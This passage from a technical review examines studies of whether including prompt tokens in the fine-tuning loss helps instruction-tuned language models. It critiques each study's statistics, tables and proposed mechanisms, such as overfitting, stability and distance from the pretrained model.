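- The winning Mistral-7B setting has a prompt weight of zero. It scored 59.20, while its four near-duplicates scored between 42.99 and 46.55.

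It is fairer to pick the setting that was best before DPO, so that chance variation in DPO training can't influence the choice. The average gain is then 2.44%, with improvements in nine combinations and declines in six. Without the odd Llama-3.2-1B run on Alpaca, the average gain would be about 1.7%.

After DPO, the weighted model's advantage disappeared for Llama-3-8B on Tülu 2, which had shown one of the largest and most consistent gains before DPO. The baseline rose from 54.11 to 56.91, while the weighted model fell from 62.70 to 56.20. For Llama-3.2-1B on the same data, most of the gain remained. Preference training seems to remove some of the differences that the fine-tuning loss creates, but one run per setting isn't enough to estimate how much.

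### Sensitivity to prompt wording

A model should give much the same answer if a user misspells a word or rephrases a question. Chatterjee and colleagues measured this on variants of 5,000 Alpaca prompts using the Prompt Sensitivity Index, which is lower when such changes affect the model less.

Ordinary response-only loss gave the least sensitive model in only one of the 15 combinations. In ten, the least sensitive model was trained with loss only on prompt tokens. Many of these models score poorly on the benchmarks, though, and low sensitivity isn't useful if a model answers badly however the user phrases the question.

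Compared with response-only loss, full-sequence loss reduced sensitivity for all three Llama models trained on Tülu 2, with the largest drop in Llama-3-8B, where the index fell from 1.03 to 0.41. But it increased sensitivity in nine of the 15 combinations, including four of the five models trained on LIMA.

The paper also claims that lower response weights consistently reduce sensitivity, but its own scores often show an increase. For Llama-3.2-1B on LIMA with a prompt weight of 0.2, lowering the response weight from 1 to 0.2 raised the index from 0.84 to 0.93.

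### Do short responses call for a higher weight?

The studies appear to disagree about whether prompt loss is more useful with short or long responses. Shi and colleagues report that it helps most when instructions are long and outputs are short, and Huerta-Enochian and Ko found a significant effect only on short-response data. But Chatterjee and colleagues report that the best prompt weight tends to be higher when responses are longer relative to prompts.

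Their evidence for this is a rank correlation of 0.5 across three datasets. Three datasets can be ranked in only six orders, and half of those give a correlation of 0.5 or more. The average best prompt weight was 0.20 for Tülu 2, 0.35 for LIMA and 0.36 for Alpaca, and if the last two figures had been swapped, the correlation would have been 1. The datasets also differ in size, topic and number of training passes, so even a perfect correlation would be weak evidence about length.

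The same paper reports a stronger correlation of −0.7 between the best prompt weight and the length of the prompts in each benchmark. With five benchmarks, a correlation at least that strong in either direction would occur by chance almost a quarter of the time.

The disagreement may also be smaller than it looks, because the best weight and the size of the benefit are separate quantities. Huerta-Enochian and Ko fitted another model to predict the best weight from the response-to-prompt ratio, using the three Alpaca datasets and two more they made by prompt inversion. In the table, "generated answers" covers AlpacaEval, PandaLM and the written form of TruthfulQA. The prompt shares are calculated from the weights and ratios.

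| Response-to-prompt ratio | Best weight, all tasks | Prompt share | Best weight, generated answers | Prompt share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.155 | 24% | 0.292 | 37% |
| 1.0 | 0.155 | 13% | 0.321 | 24% |
| 1.5 | 0.183 | 11% | 0.385 | 20% |
| 2.0 | 0.239 | 11% | 0.679 | 25% |

Here too, as responses get longer, the best weight rises and the choice of weight matters less. Above a ratio of 2, the predicted scores at the best and worst weights usually differ by less than 5% of the score range. Huerta-Enochian and Ko describe these predictions as an exercise rather than an authoritative guide.

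The best prompt loss weight could rise with the response-to-prompt length ratio because, as responses get longer relative to prompts, each prompt token needs a higher weight for the prompt to have the same overall influence. If prompts should always receive 20% of the total weight, the best prompt loss weight is a quarter of the ratio, or 0.125 at a ratio of 0.5 and 0.5 at a ratio of 2.

The average best weights from Chatterjee and colleagues are consistent with this. Dividing the average prompt weight by the average response weight gives about 0.34 for Tülu 2, 0.73 for Alpaca and 0.58 for LIMA. After accounting for the length ratios, prompts receive roughly 17%, 9% and 5% of the total weight. Tülu 2, which has the shortest responses relative to its prompts, therefore has the lowest relative weight per prompt token but the highest share of weight on prompts. This calculation is rough because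 it uses averages of noisy best weights, and all three datasets have responses longer than their prompts. Still, it shows that a higher best prompt weight for long responses is compatible with a larger benefit for short ones.

The stronger disagreement is about whether the weight matters at all when responses are long, so it isn't safe to assume that it never does. Huerta-Enochian and Ko found no significant effect on cleaned Alpaca with two closely related base models. Chatterjee and colleagues found large gains for Mistral-7B and losses for Llama-3.2-3B on a similar cleaned edition.

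### Training on prompts alone

The grid also includes models trained only to predict prompts. On Tülu 2, Chatterjee and colleagues found that prompt-only training improved on the base model on every benchmark except AlpacaEval, even though these models weren't trained to write the reference responses. Llama-3-8B's average score rose from 38.0 to between 52 and 53, almost as high as with response-only loss. Mistral-7B's average rose from 36.6 to at most 47.0, far below its response-only score of 63.7.

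On the smaller datasets, the improvements were mainly on IFEval. Prompt-only training on Alpaca did not raise the overall average for any of the five models, and it lowered the average for Llama-3-8B from 38.0 to about 27. With LIMA, only Gemma-2-2B improved overall.

The paper suggests that large collections of prompts without responses could be useful for instruction tuning. But some of Tülu 2's sources include multi-turn conversations and tasks with worked examples. If earlier assistant replies or example answers counted as part of the prompt, the "prompt-only" models also learned from answers. A test on single questions with no answers in them would show whether training on prompts alone helps.

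### Training on responses without instructions

The opposite extreme is to remove the instruction, so that the model learns to write responses without seeing what they respond to. Masking, by contrast, leaves the prompt in the context. An and Kim's *Response Tuning* (2024) and Hewitt and colleagues' *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (2024) explore this removal. Chatterjee and colleagues cite them for the finding that a model trained this way can still learn to follow instructions, but think the finding needs further validation.

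If the finding holds up, pretraining may already give a model much of the ability to match answers to questions, and fine-tuning may mostly train it to produce text that looks like an answer. This could also explain the large gains on AlpacaDataShort. On that dataset, the prompt loss trains the model to predict an assistant's answer before the question appears in the text, which is close to training on responses without instructions.

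## Single comparisons reported inside larger projects

Shi and colleagues, Huerta-Enochian and Ko, and Chatterjee and colleagues studied prompt loss as their main subject. Other researchers have compared training with and without it as part of larger projects, often with one model per setting and a few lines of discussion. These comparisons are less thorough, but they cover models, languages and kinds of data that the dedicated studies leave out.

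### GPT-1's auxiliary loss

The earliest of these comparisons, in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training* (2018) by Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues, predates chat models. The paper introduced OpenAI's GPT-1. The researchers pretrained it on about 7,000 unpublished books and then fine-tuned it separately for each of a range of tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. The input text corresponds to the prompt and the label to the response. A new output layer computes the label's probability from the network's final vector, so the model doesn't write the label as a token.

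During fine-tuning, the model also kept learning to predict the input text, and this auxiliary loss had a weight of 0.5. The formula in the paper sums the loss over the input tokens, so a 40-token input would receive 95% of the total weight and its label 5%. If the code averaged over the tokens instead, the input would receive a third.

According to the paper, the auxiliary loss improved generalisation and sped up learning. But in the paper's ablation, an experiment that removes one component to see what it contributes, the mean score was 74.7 with the auxiliary loss and 75.0 without it. Skipping pretraining, by comparison, lowered the mean by 14.8 points. The ablation used eight tasks from *GLUE* (2018), a benchmark of English sentence understanding. The table lists them from the smallest training set to the largest. The sizes come from *ElaLoRA* (2025), except for STS-B, whose size comes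 from Radford and colleagues.

| Task | Training examples | With input loss | Without | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE (inference) | 2,500 | 56.0 | 54.4 | +1.6 |
| MRPC (paraphrase) | 3,700 | 82.3 | 84.9 | −2.6 |
| STS-B (similarity) | 5,700 | 82.0 | 83.2 | −1.2 |
| CoLA (grammar) | 8,500 | 45.4 | 47.9 | −2.5 |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 67,000 | 91.3 | 92.0 | −0.7 |
| QNLI (inference) | 108,000 | 88.1 | 86.9 | +1.2 |
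| QQP (paraphrase) | 364,000 | 70.3 | 69.8 | +0.5 |
| MNLI (inference) | 393,000 | 81.8 | 81.1 | +0.7 |

Radford and colleagues concluded that the auxiliary loss helps on larger datasets but not on smaller ones. Shi and colleagues later reported the opposite for instruction data, where the gain shrank as the dataset grew.

The evidence for the GPT-1 trend is mixed. Scores rose on the three largest datasets and fell on four of the five smallest, but they rose most on RTE, the smallest. The rank correlation between dataset size and gain is 0.86 without RTE and 0.24 with it. The RTE result may be misleading, since the test set has about 3,000 examples and a gain of 1.6 points is only 48 answers. That is about 1.2 standard errors if we treat the two models' scores as independent, and neither model did much better than guessing.

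The type of task could also explain the pattern. Scores rose on all three inference tasks, whatever the size of the dataset. The best comparison of size alone is between the two paraphrase tasks, where the score rose 0.5 points on the dataset of 364,000 examples and fell 2.6 on the dataset of 3,700. The table gives a single score for each result and doesn't show how much scores would vary between training runs.

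Even if the trend is real, it may not apply to current models. GPT-1 was pretrained only on books, so learning to predict hundreds of thousands of news sentences or web questions could have taught it a lot about kinds of text that were rare in its pretraining data. A small dataset would have taught it less. Current base models have already been pretrained on a huge amount of such text.

### Weights chosen by users of OpenAI's service

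OpenAI later offered a similar option, the prompt loss weight, in its fine-tuning service. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) cites the GPT-1 work when it describes the setting. Several research teams that fine-tuned GPT-3 through the service reported different preferred weights.

*Self-Instruct* (2022) describes fine-tuning the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on instructions and responses that GPT-3 had generated. The team kept the service's default settings but set the prompt loss weight to 0 because they found that "this works better in our case". They give no scores for the alternative in their description of the fine-tuning. If the alternative was the default weight of 0.01, the difference is surprising, because prompts as long as the responses would have received only 1% of the total weight. A small difference between two runs could easily be noise.

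*Training Language Models with Language Feedback* reports fine-tuning on only 100 examples, with summaries as the responses. Summaries are normally much shorter than the text they summarise. With so few examples and such short responses, prompt loss should help if Shi and colleagues are right. The team tried prompt-loss weights of 0.01, 0.025, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 with five-fold cross-validation and chose 0.01. That was the lowest weight they tried, so it's unclear from this search whether 0 would have been better.

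If the prompts were ten times as long as the summaries, they would have received 9% of the total weight at a prompt weight of 0.01 and 67% at 0.2. The result is therefore evidence only against weighting prompts heavily.

Wutschitz and colleagues, in *Rethinking Privacy in Machine Learning Pipelines from an Information Flow Control Perspective* (2023), chose a much higher prompt loss weight, 0.5, after finding that raising it improved performance. They were fine-tuning GPT-3 on text from the scientific publisher Elsevier. They wanted to train on continuous text, but the service accepted only prompts paired with completions, so they trained the model to predict each next sentence.

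Wutschitz and colleagues explain the improvement by saying that a higher prompt-loss weight makes the task more like ordinary language modelling, which was their goal. Their prompts and responses were the same kind of text, and they wanted the model to learn both. This is a good reason to use prompt loss when adapting a model to a body of documents, but it is weak evidence about chat data, where the model will never need to write the prompts.

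They monitored training and validation loss during the search but warn that losses at different weights may not be comparable, because the weight changes the range of the loss.

A fourth user of the service, Kozachek (2023), chose a weight of 0.1 without explaining why, according to Huerta-Enochian and Ko.

### Four instruction datasets in QLoRA

*QLoRA* (2023) introduced a way to fine-tune large models with little memory by compressing the model's weights to four bits each and training only small matrices added to them. An appendix compares full-sequence loss with response-only loss on a 7-billion-parameter model and four instruction datasets, limited to 52,000 examples. The scores are the percentage of MMLU questions answered correctly, with five worked examples in each prompt.

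| Dataset | Full-sequence loss | Response-only loss | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnatural Instructions | 36.2 | 38.0 | −1.8 |
| Chip2 | 33.7 | 34.5 | −0.8 |
| Alpaca | 38.1 | 39.0 | −0.9 |
| FLAN v2 | 42.0 | 42.9 | −0.9 |
| Mean | 37.5 | 38.6 | −1.1 |

Training on the prompts lowered the score every time. The worked examples show the model how to format its answers, so these scores probably depend less on phrasing than those of Chatterjee and colleagues, who tested MMLU without worked examples. The FLAN v2 result fits poorly with the theory that prompt loss helps when responses are short, because many of FLAN v2's 1,836 tasks have short answers. Shi and colleagues took most of their short-response data from FLAN v2 and Dolly.

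But the differences are small, and the appendix doesn't state how many runs each score represents. In another experiment in the same appendix, the model trained on 50,000 examples from Unnatural Instructions scored 38.1 after one pass through the data, 42.2 after two and 38.1 after three, so a difference of 1.8 on that dataset could easily be noise. Scores on the other two datasets in that experiment were steadier, and the agreement across all four datasets in the table is better evidence than any single row. If the losses were equally good, all four differences would have the same sign one time in eight.

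The dataset affected scores much more than the choice of loss did. With response-only loss, the model trained on FLAN v2 scored 8.4 points higher than the one trained on Chip2.

*QLoRA* also did not test whether prompt loss affected the quality of chat answers. Its best-known chat models, called Guanaco, were trained on whole conversations, including the users' messages, from OASST1, a crowdsourced collection of chats. Guanaco's success shows that a model trained this way can be a good assistant, but not whether masking the users' messages would have made it better.

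### Mathematics in African languages

Ogundepo, Oladipo and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Multilingual Math Reasoning for African Languages*, suggest that loss on prompt tokens might help a model learn a language it knows poorly. The prompts are in that language, and masking them removes part of the little text available for training.

The researchers used GPT-4o to write 30,000 school mathematics problems with step-by-step solutions in nine languages, including Yoruba, Hausa and Swahili. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on them twice, once with each loss. Their code sums the token losses, so including the prompts didn't reduce the weight of the response tokens. The test has 250 problems in each language, and GPT-4o judges whether each answer is correct.

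| Test language | Full-sequence loss | Response-only loss | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoruba | 25.6 | 19.6 | +6.0 |
| Swahili | 54.4 | 50.8 | +3.6 |
| Zulu | 24.0 | 21.6 | +2.4 |
| Hausa | 32.4 | 32.8 | −0.4 |
| Igbo | 22.0 | 23.6 | −1.6 |
| French | 51.6 | 53.2 | −1.6 |
| English | 65.6 | 69.2 | −3.6 |
| Mean | 39.4 | 38.7 | +0.7 |

The paper overstates this result by listing it among its main findings as evidence that masking prompts worsens performance in low-resource languages. Masking did better in four of the seven languages, and the overall difference is 12 answers out of 1,750. In the five African languages alone, including prompt tokens in the loss raised the score by 2.0 points, or 25 answers out of 1,250. That is only about 1.1 standard errors, without counting variation between training runs.

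There was probably a lot of such variation. Ogundepo and colleagues also trained with full-sequence loss on 10,000 and 20,000 examples. The English score was 67.6 with 10,000 examples, 59.6 with 20,000 and 65.6 with 30,000. Those changes are larger than any difference in score between the losses except the one for Yoruba.

The pattern across languages partly fits the team's explanation. English and French, which weren't among the nine training languages, did worse with prompt loss, while the African languages did better on average. Prompt loss may have pushed the model further toward the training languages at the expense of the others. But the prompts weren't ideal to learn from. The team checked 100 of them by hand and found unnatural phrasing, wrong words and grammatical errors, including expressions that didn't match normal Yoruba usage. It would take several runs with each loss to tell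 whether the Yoruba gain is real.

### User turns and long reasoning traces

Most of the experiments so far use single questions with fairly short answers. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook*, from October 2025, reports a test on newer kinds of data, run during the development of SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model. SmolLM3 can either answer directly or write out its reasoning first, and its training data includes multi-turn conversations and long reasoning traces.

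In Hugging Face's playbook, masking the users' messages usually made little difference, "providing just a few points of improvement". The largest effect was on IFEval. Hugging Face suggests that a model trained with the mask is less likely to repeat the prompt and follows the prompt's constraints more closely. The playbook doesn't state the number of runs. It also describes the average effects of the learning rate and of extra passes through the data as a few points, so masking had about as much effect as those settings.

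Chatterjee and colleagues found nearly the opposite: the best prompt weights were higher for IFEval than for their other four benchmarks. The two projects used different models and data, and their results give no reliable rule for instruction following.

The playbook also gives token counts for the six datasets in its initial training mixture, which allow a rough estimate of how much including prompts in the loss could matter. The summary row implies a response-to-prompt ratio of about 8, but it weights the datasets equally, and one of them has only 835 examples with responses of nearly 10,000 tokens each. Weighting by the number of examples gives a ratio of about 2.8. For the examples without reasoning, the ratio is about 1.1, so prompts would make up 47% of the terms in a full-sequence loss. For those with reasoning, the ratio is about 12, and prompts would make up 8%.

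These shares are approximate because the published counts don't quite add up and because the context in a long conversation probably includes earlier assistant replies, which the mask leaves in the loss. Still, whether the loss includes the question matters less as the reasoning traces get longer.

### Unusual tokenisations

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, removed the prompt mask to find out why fine-tuned models cope well with text that is tokenised in ways they never saw in training. A tokeniser normally divides a given text in only one way, but the same text can also be split into smaller pieces, down to single characters. Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct kept 90.8% of its performance across 20 benchmarks when every prompt was split into characters.

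Base models respond to such prompts with misspelled nonsense. In tests on Llama-3.1-8B, both the base and fine-tuned models could recognise the words but couldn't tell the unusual tokenisation from a spelling mistake. Zheng and colleagues think the base model continues in what looks like the same misspelled style, while the fine-tuned model has learned to answer fluently whatever the prompt looks like.

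The loss mask could plausibly explain that difference, since it stops fine-tuning from training the model to continue the user's text. To test this, the team fine-tuned the base version of Llama-3.2-1B on a set of precise instructions from Tülu 3, with and without the mask. The model trained without the mask was still robust to character-level prompts.

The result depended on the chat template. When the team joined instructions and responses without any template, the share of correctly spelled words in the answers fell from 0.786 to 0.070. A plain template that labelled the question and the answer was enough to keep the ability. When the team kept the template but filled it with the two halves of a single response, the score was 0.181, so the model also needed to see two different speakers.

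This experiment is relevant to the worry that prompt loss makes a model write like its users. The model learned to predict both sides of the conversation and still kept the two distinct. Prompts made up about a quarter of the training text, judging by Hugging Face's token counts for the same dataset. But the training prompts were ordinary, correctly tokenised text, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if the model learned to predict messages full of real spelling mistakes.

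### What a single run can show

One run per setting is enough to detect a very large effect, such as the collapse in spelling without a chat template. It can also provide evidence against a large effect in the setup tested. But most of the differences in these projects are only a point or two, and one run per setting can't reliably distinguish those from chance.

Scores for the near-duplicate settings in Chatterjee and colleagues' grid have a standard deviation of about 0.65 points. If that is typical, two runs with equally good losses would differ by more than 1.8 points about one time in twenty. An experimenter would need about seven runs with each loss to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of one point. Comparisons on a single benchmark would need more runs, because those scores are usually noisier than a mean over five benchmarks.

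Selective reporting is harder to correct for. Suppose 20 teams each try adding prompt loss once, and it has no real effect. About ten will see a higher score by chance. If those ten adopt it and report the improvement, while the others keep the default and write nothing, a reader will find ten reports in favour and none against.

Results that contradict common practice are also more interesting to publish. Ogundepo and colleagues presented their result in favour of prompt loss as a main contribution, while *QLoRA* reported its result in favour of the usual practice in an appendix. This would bias the published record toward prompt loss. The opposite bias is also possible, since a team that already masks prompts may mention a comparison only when it supports masking. Teams using OpenAI's service had more reason to mention the prompt-loss weight if they changed it from 0.01, which could make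 users seem more divided than they were.

### The comparisons by response-to-prompt ratio

In these comparisons, the gains from prompt loss aren't concentrated at low ratios of response length to prompt length, as they should be if short responses were the main reason to use it. Negative numbers mean that response-only loss did better. GPT-1 has the lowest ratio, and its average effect was slightly negative. The only measured gain in an overall mean comes from training on step-by-step solutions, which were probably longer than the problems. This evidence is weak because lengths are missing for most of the projects, and the ratios marked "probably" are guesses based on the type of data.

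| Response-to-prompt ratio | Comparison | Effect of adding or increasing prompt loss |
|---|---|---|
| Far below 1 | Radford and colleagues, eight GLUE tasks | −0.4 points on average, from −2.6 to +1.6 |
| Probably below 1 | *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, summaries | worse above 0.01; 0 not tried |
| Probably below 1 | *QLoRA*, FLAN v2 | −0.9 points on MMLU |
| Probably about 1 | Wutschitz and colleagues, next sentences | better; 0.5 chosen |
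| 2.4 | *QLoRA*, Alpaca | −0.9 points on MMLU |
| About 2.8 | Hugging Face, chats and reasoning | worse by "a few points" |
| About 3.2 | Zheng and colleagues, precise instructions | robustness to tokenisation remained |
| Probably above 1 | Ogundepo and colleagues, mathematics | +0.7 points overall, +2.0 in African languages |
| Unknown | *QLoRA*, Chip2 and Unnatural Instructions | −0.8 and −1.8 points on MMLU |
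| Unknown | *Self-Instruct*, generated instructions | worse; 0 chosen |

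## Overfitting and output length measured in the trained models

Benchmark scores can show that prompt loss helped a model, but not why. Shi and colleagues think it reduces overfitting. In their view, a model trained on short responses or few examples soon fits the peculiarities of those responses, and training it to predict the prompts as well limits this. Another possibility is that prompt loss mainly makes the model's answers longer, which judges tend to reward. Researchers have tested both explanations with measurements on the trained models.

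### Training loss and test loss

A model overfits when it improves on the training examples by learning things that don't carry over to new ones. Shi and colleagues checked for this by measuring the loss of two models trained on LIMA, both on LIMA itself and on a random 10% of Tülu 2. They counted only response tokens for both models, so the losses are comparable even though one model had also trained on prompts.

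| Training method | Response loss on LIMA | Response loss on Tülu 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Response-only loss | 1.37 | 1.32 |
| Instruction modelling | 1.45 | 1.17 |

The response-only model had a lower loss than the instruction-modelling model on the responses it had trained on, but a higher loss on new ones. Part of what it learned was therefore probably specific to LIMA's 1,030 examples, and instruction modelling seems to have reduced this overfitting. Models trained on Alpagasus Dolly 3k and Less MMLU Chat showed the same pattern.

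The overfitting was mild, at least on LIMA. A loss of 1.37 means the model gave the correct token a typical probability of about 25%, whereas a model that had memorised the responses would give it close to 100%. On Tülu 2, the typical probability was 27% with response-only loss and 31% with instruction modelling.

The same pattern could appear if prompt loss merely slowed the learning of responses. A model partway through training also has a higher training loss than at the end, and it may have a lower test loss if the later steps mostly overfit. To separate the two explanations, one could stop response-only training when its loss on LIMA falls to 1.45 and then measure its loss on Tülu 2. If that loss were about 1.17, stopping early would work as well as prompt loss.

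Tülu 2 also differs in kind from LIMA, so the test measures how well training on one dataset transfers to another. A model might do well by staying close to the pretrained model. Chatterjee and colleagues found that Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B predicted Tülu 2's responses about as well before training on them as after. If the same is true of Llama-2-7B, training on LIMA may have raised its loss on Tülu 2, and prompt loss may have limited that increase without teaching the model anything new. The pretrained model's loss on the same sample would show whether this happened, but Shi and colleagues compare only the two fine-tuned models.

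A lower test loss didn't lead to better answers either. LIMA is the only one of the seven main datasets where instruction modelling did not raise the AlpacaEval scores.

Chatterjee and colleagues also see signs of reduced overfitting in their own models. With the best-scoring prompt and response weights, the training responses were about as probable as under response-only loss, and in some cases less probable. But a lower probability could also mean that the model learned less, and they did not measure the probability of responses in new examples. The models were also trained for only one pass through 150,000 examples, which leaves much less room for overfitting than several passes through a small dataset.

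### Overlap with the training responses

Another way to look for overfitting is to give a model its training prompts and check how closely its answers match the reference responses. BLEU, a score designed for machine translation, measures how many sequences of one to four words a text shares with a reference. It runs from 0 to 100 and penalises texts shorter than the reference. Shi and colleagues generated the answers by always choosing the most probable next token.

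| Training data | Response-only loss | Instruction modelling | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less BBH ICL | 60.96 | 53.94 | −7.02 |
| Less Tydiqa | 69.21 | 65.63 | −3.58 |
| Less MMLU Chat | 72.43 | 69.20 | −3.23 |
| Alpagasus Dolly 3k | 60.99 | 59.04 | −1.95 |
| Alpagasus Alpaca 5k | 72.26 | 70.50 | −1.76 |
| Alpagasus Dolly 9k | 61.76 | 60.61 | −1.15 |
| LIMA | 18.15 | 17.30 | −0.85 |

Instruction modelling lowered the overlap on every dataset, and the drop was largest on the three datasets with the shortest responses relative to their prompts. This fits the idea that prompt loss has more influence when prompts make up more of the text.

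A high BLEU score does not always indicate overfitting. If a training prompt asks for the capital of France, a good model should match the reference exactly. To show overfitting, the researchers would have to compare overlap on training prompts with overlap on similar prompts outside the training set. BLEU also works poorly for very short responses, because a two-word answer contains no three- or four-word sequences to match.

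The drops in BLEU don't predict where prompt loss helped. Across the seven datasets, the size of the drop correlates at about 0.5 with the gain on AlpacaEval 1.0 and at about −0.5 with the gain on standard tasks. With only seven points, neither correlation is clearly different from zero. Dolly 9k had the largest gain on both tests and almost the smallest drop in BLEU. If the gains came mainly from less copying of the training responses, its BLEU should have dropped more.

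Huerta-Enochian and Ko made a similar measurement with 10,000 prompts from AlpacaDataShort. BLEU stayed near 80 for prompt weights from 0 to about 0.1, then fell as the weight rose further. A high score is better evidence of memorised responses here, because most of the examples ask the model to guess which question led to a given answer, and there are usually many ways to word the question. A model that nearly always produces the original wording has probably memorised it.

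But scores on their short-answer benchmarks mostly peaked at weights between 0.01 and 0.1, where BLEU had barely changed, so reduced memorisation of responses can't explain those gains. It might explain some of the gains on long answers, which continued at higher weights.

### Scores over repeated passes

If response-only training overfits, the overfitting should get worse with more passes through the same data. Over two to ten passes, instruction modelling generally kept a higher mean score on standard tasks than response-only training did. Shi and colleagues call this a lower "instruction tuning tax", meaning that the model loses less of its original ability.

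This evidence is useful because it doesn't depend on a judge or on the wording of the training responses. It would support the overfitting explanation more strongly if the gap between the losses widened with each pass. A constant gap could come from a change early in training, such as in how the model formats its answers.

### Did prompt loss stabilise training?

OpenAI justified a small prompt weight by saying it could stabilise training when responses are short. To test this, Huerta-Enochian and Ko divided the standard deviation of the training loss by its mean over five-step windows. This ratio is higher when the loss fluctuates more.

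As the prompt weight rose from zero, the variation in the loss increased sharply at small weights, then slowly declined to its lowest point at a weight of 1. This happened with all three Alpaca datasets and both base models, including the datasets where the weight had no clear effect on performance.

The steadiness of the loss also didn't track the benchmark scores. At a weight of 0.01, OpenAI's old default, the loss was about as steady as at zero, but the models scored better. The loss was steadiest at a weight of 1, but scores on four of the short-answer and multiple-choice tests were falling. Huerta-Enochian and Ko tentatively conclude that steadiness doesn't drive the benefit.

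That seems right for this measure of stability, but OpenAI may have meant a different kind. A steady training loss doesn't guarantee steady gradients, and the losses being compared are calculated over different tokens. A developer might care more about whether repeated training runs give similar models. Testing that would require several random seeds for each weight, and this experiment used only one.

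### Distance from the pretrained model

Huerta-Enochian and Ko also measured how far training moved the network's parameters from their pretrained values. On AlpacaDataShort, the parameters moved least at small prompt weights above zero, and much farther at a weight of zero and at weights above about 0.1.

This surprised the researchers because small prompt weights also made the loss less steady, and they expected an unsteady loss to move the parameters more. They found no obvious reason for the unsteadiness either. Learning to predict prompts is unlikely to be the cause, since the smallest nonzero prompt weight they tried, 0.0005, gives the prompts in AlpacaDataShort only about 0.6% of the total weight.

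One possible explanation is that the code divides the summed loss by the number of response tokens when the prompt weight is zero, but by the number of all tokens when the weight is above zero. If responses make up 5% of one batch and 10% of the next, the loss at a tiny prompt weight would then roughly double between them, even if the model predicts both equally well. At higher weights, prompt tokens contribute more to the sum, so the loss would depend less on the share of response tokens in the batch.

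The unsteady loss could then lead to smaller steps, because the models were trained with optimisers from the Adam family, which move parameters less when gradients vary. For example, if a parameter's gradient alternates between 0.2 and 1.8, the average is 1, but Adam's step is about 22% smaller than with a constant gradient of 1.

This explanation is speculative but easy to test. An experimenter could keep the prompt weight at zero, divide the loss by the total number of tokens, and see whether the parameters stay closer to the pretrained model. If they did, some of the apparent benefit of a small prompt weight could come from smaller steps, which a lower learning rate might also provide.

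### The two-mechanism account

Huerta-Enochian and Ko propose that, on short-response data, a small prompt-loss weight keeps the parameters close to the pretrained model, which preserves abilities that short-answer and multiple-choice tests depend on. They suggest that a large weight reduces overfitting to the short responses and leads to longer answers, which raises scores on AlpacaEval and PandaLM. The short-answer scores fall again at large weights, which they attribute to the parameters moving too far from the pretrained model.

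The account fits the measurements, but the researchers devised it after seeing them. Changing the prompt weight changes the loss, the parameters, the answer length and the overlap with the training data together, and any of these could correlate with the benchmark scores without causing them. The account also relies on two mechanisms that work at different weights, so it could fit many patterns of results.

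Changing one of these quantities directly would give stronger evidence. *Improving Instruct Models for Free* (2025) does this for the distance from the pretrained model by moving the parameters of finished chat models part of the way back toward their base models. With Llama-2 70B, keeping 62.5% of the change from the base model improved performance on tasks with worked examples in the prompt by 5.9% and lowered the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 by at most 1%. The gain was 4.9% for Llama-3 70B with the same setting and 1.7% for Llama-3.3 70B with 75% of the change kept. These gains and losses are relative to the original chat model's score.

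In most cases, the complete chat model had the best AlpacaEval win rate. These results support the idea that staying closer to the pretrained model can preserve some abilities, though it usually makes chat answers slightly worse. The study didn't vary the training loss, so it doesn't show that prompt loss has the same effect.

Huerta-Enochian and Ko tested more directly, in their own setup, whether small prompt weights help by keeping the model close to the pretrained one. They trained models with an added penalty on the average absolute distance between the current and pretrained parameters. The penalty didn't fully reproduce the benefit of small prompt weights, particularly on short-answer and multiple-choice tests. Closeness may therefore contribute to the benefit without fully explaining it, and it probably also matters which parameters move and in which direction.

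### Weight decay, dropout and label smoothing

The distance penalty was one of four alternatives to prompt loss in that experiment. The other three are common regularisers:

- Weight decay shrinks all parameters slightly toward zero at each step.
- Dropout randomly disables parts of the network during training. Here it disabled some of the attention links between tokens.
- Label smoothing trains the model to give most of the probability to the correct token and a little to all the others.

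The researchers applied each method to AlpacaDataShort with prompt weights of 0 and 1, and compared the best results with those from prompt weights between 0 and 1. The table gives two averages over the benchmarks, excluding the translation tests. The plain mean averages the raw scores, and the rescaled mean averages the scores after converting each benchmark to the 0-to-1 scale used in the researchers' regression.

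| Method | Plain mean, LLaMA 1 | Plain mean, Llama 2 | Rescaled mean, LLaMA 1 | Rescaled mean, Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | 0.507 | 0.537 | 0.795 | 0.773 |
| Distance penalty | 0.505 | 0.538 | 0.812 | 0.772 |
| Dropout | 0.500 | 0.541 | 0.783 | 0.805 |
| Label smoothing | 0.500 | 0.538 | 0.785 | 0.837 |
| Fractional prompt weight | 0.506 | 0.537 | 0.855 | 0.894 |

A fractional prompt weight was clearly best on the rescaled mean. On the plain mean, weight decay was slightly ahead for LLaMA 1, and dropout was ahead for Llama 2. Huerta-Enochian and Ko prefer the rescaled mean because a few benchmarks with large score changes dominate the plain mean. Rescaling also hides how small some of the differences are, so the table supports a consistent advantage on several tests but not a large improvement overall.

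Several of the alternatives did slightly better than fractional prompt weights on the group of tests that includes AlpacaEval and PandaLM. Most of the alternatives worked better with a prompt weight of 1 than with a weight of 0, so prompt loss may still be useful for long answers. Only label smoothing did marginally better without it. The best approach for long answers may be to combine full-sequence loss with another regulariser.

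The paper describes the settings for the alternative regularisers as examples, so it's unclear how thoroughly the researchers tuned them. They conclude that other regularisers can't easily replace prompt loss, which is a reasonable reading of their short-answer results, but a wider search might have found stronger alternatives.

Weight decay may also have little effect in such short training runs. Chatterjee and colleagues used a weight decay of 0.1 and a learning rate that, for most models, started near $2 \times 10^{-5}$ and fell toward zero. Over about 2,300 steps on Tülu 2, these settings would shrink the parameters by about 0.2%. Shi and colleagues used no weight decay.

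### A penalty for drifting from the pretrained model's predictions

A regulariser can also limit changes in the model's predictions without directly limiting changes in its parameters. Shi and colleagues added a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the next-token probabilities of the fine-tuned and pretrained models. In the table, a penalty strength of 0 is ordinary response-only loss. All the results appear to be for LIMA.

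| Training method | Penalty strength | Standard-task mean | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model, no fine-tuning | | 49.32 | 0.01 |
| Response-only loss | 0 | 48.79 | 2.58 |
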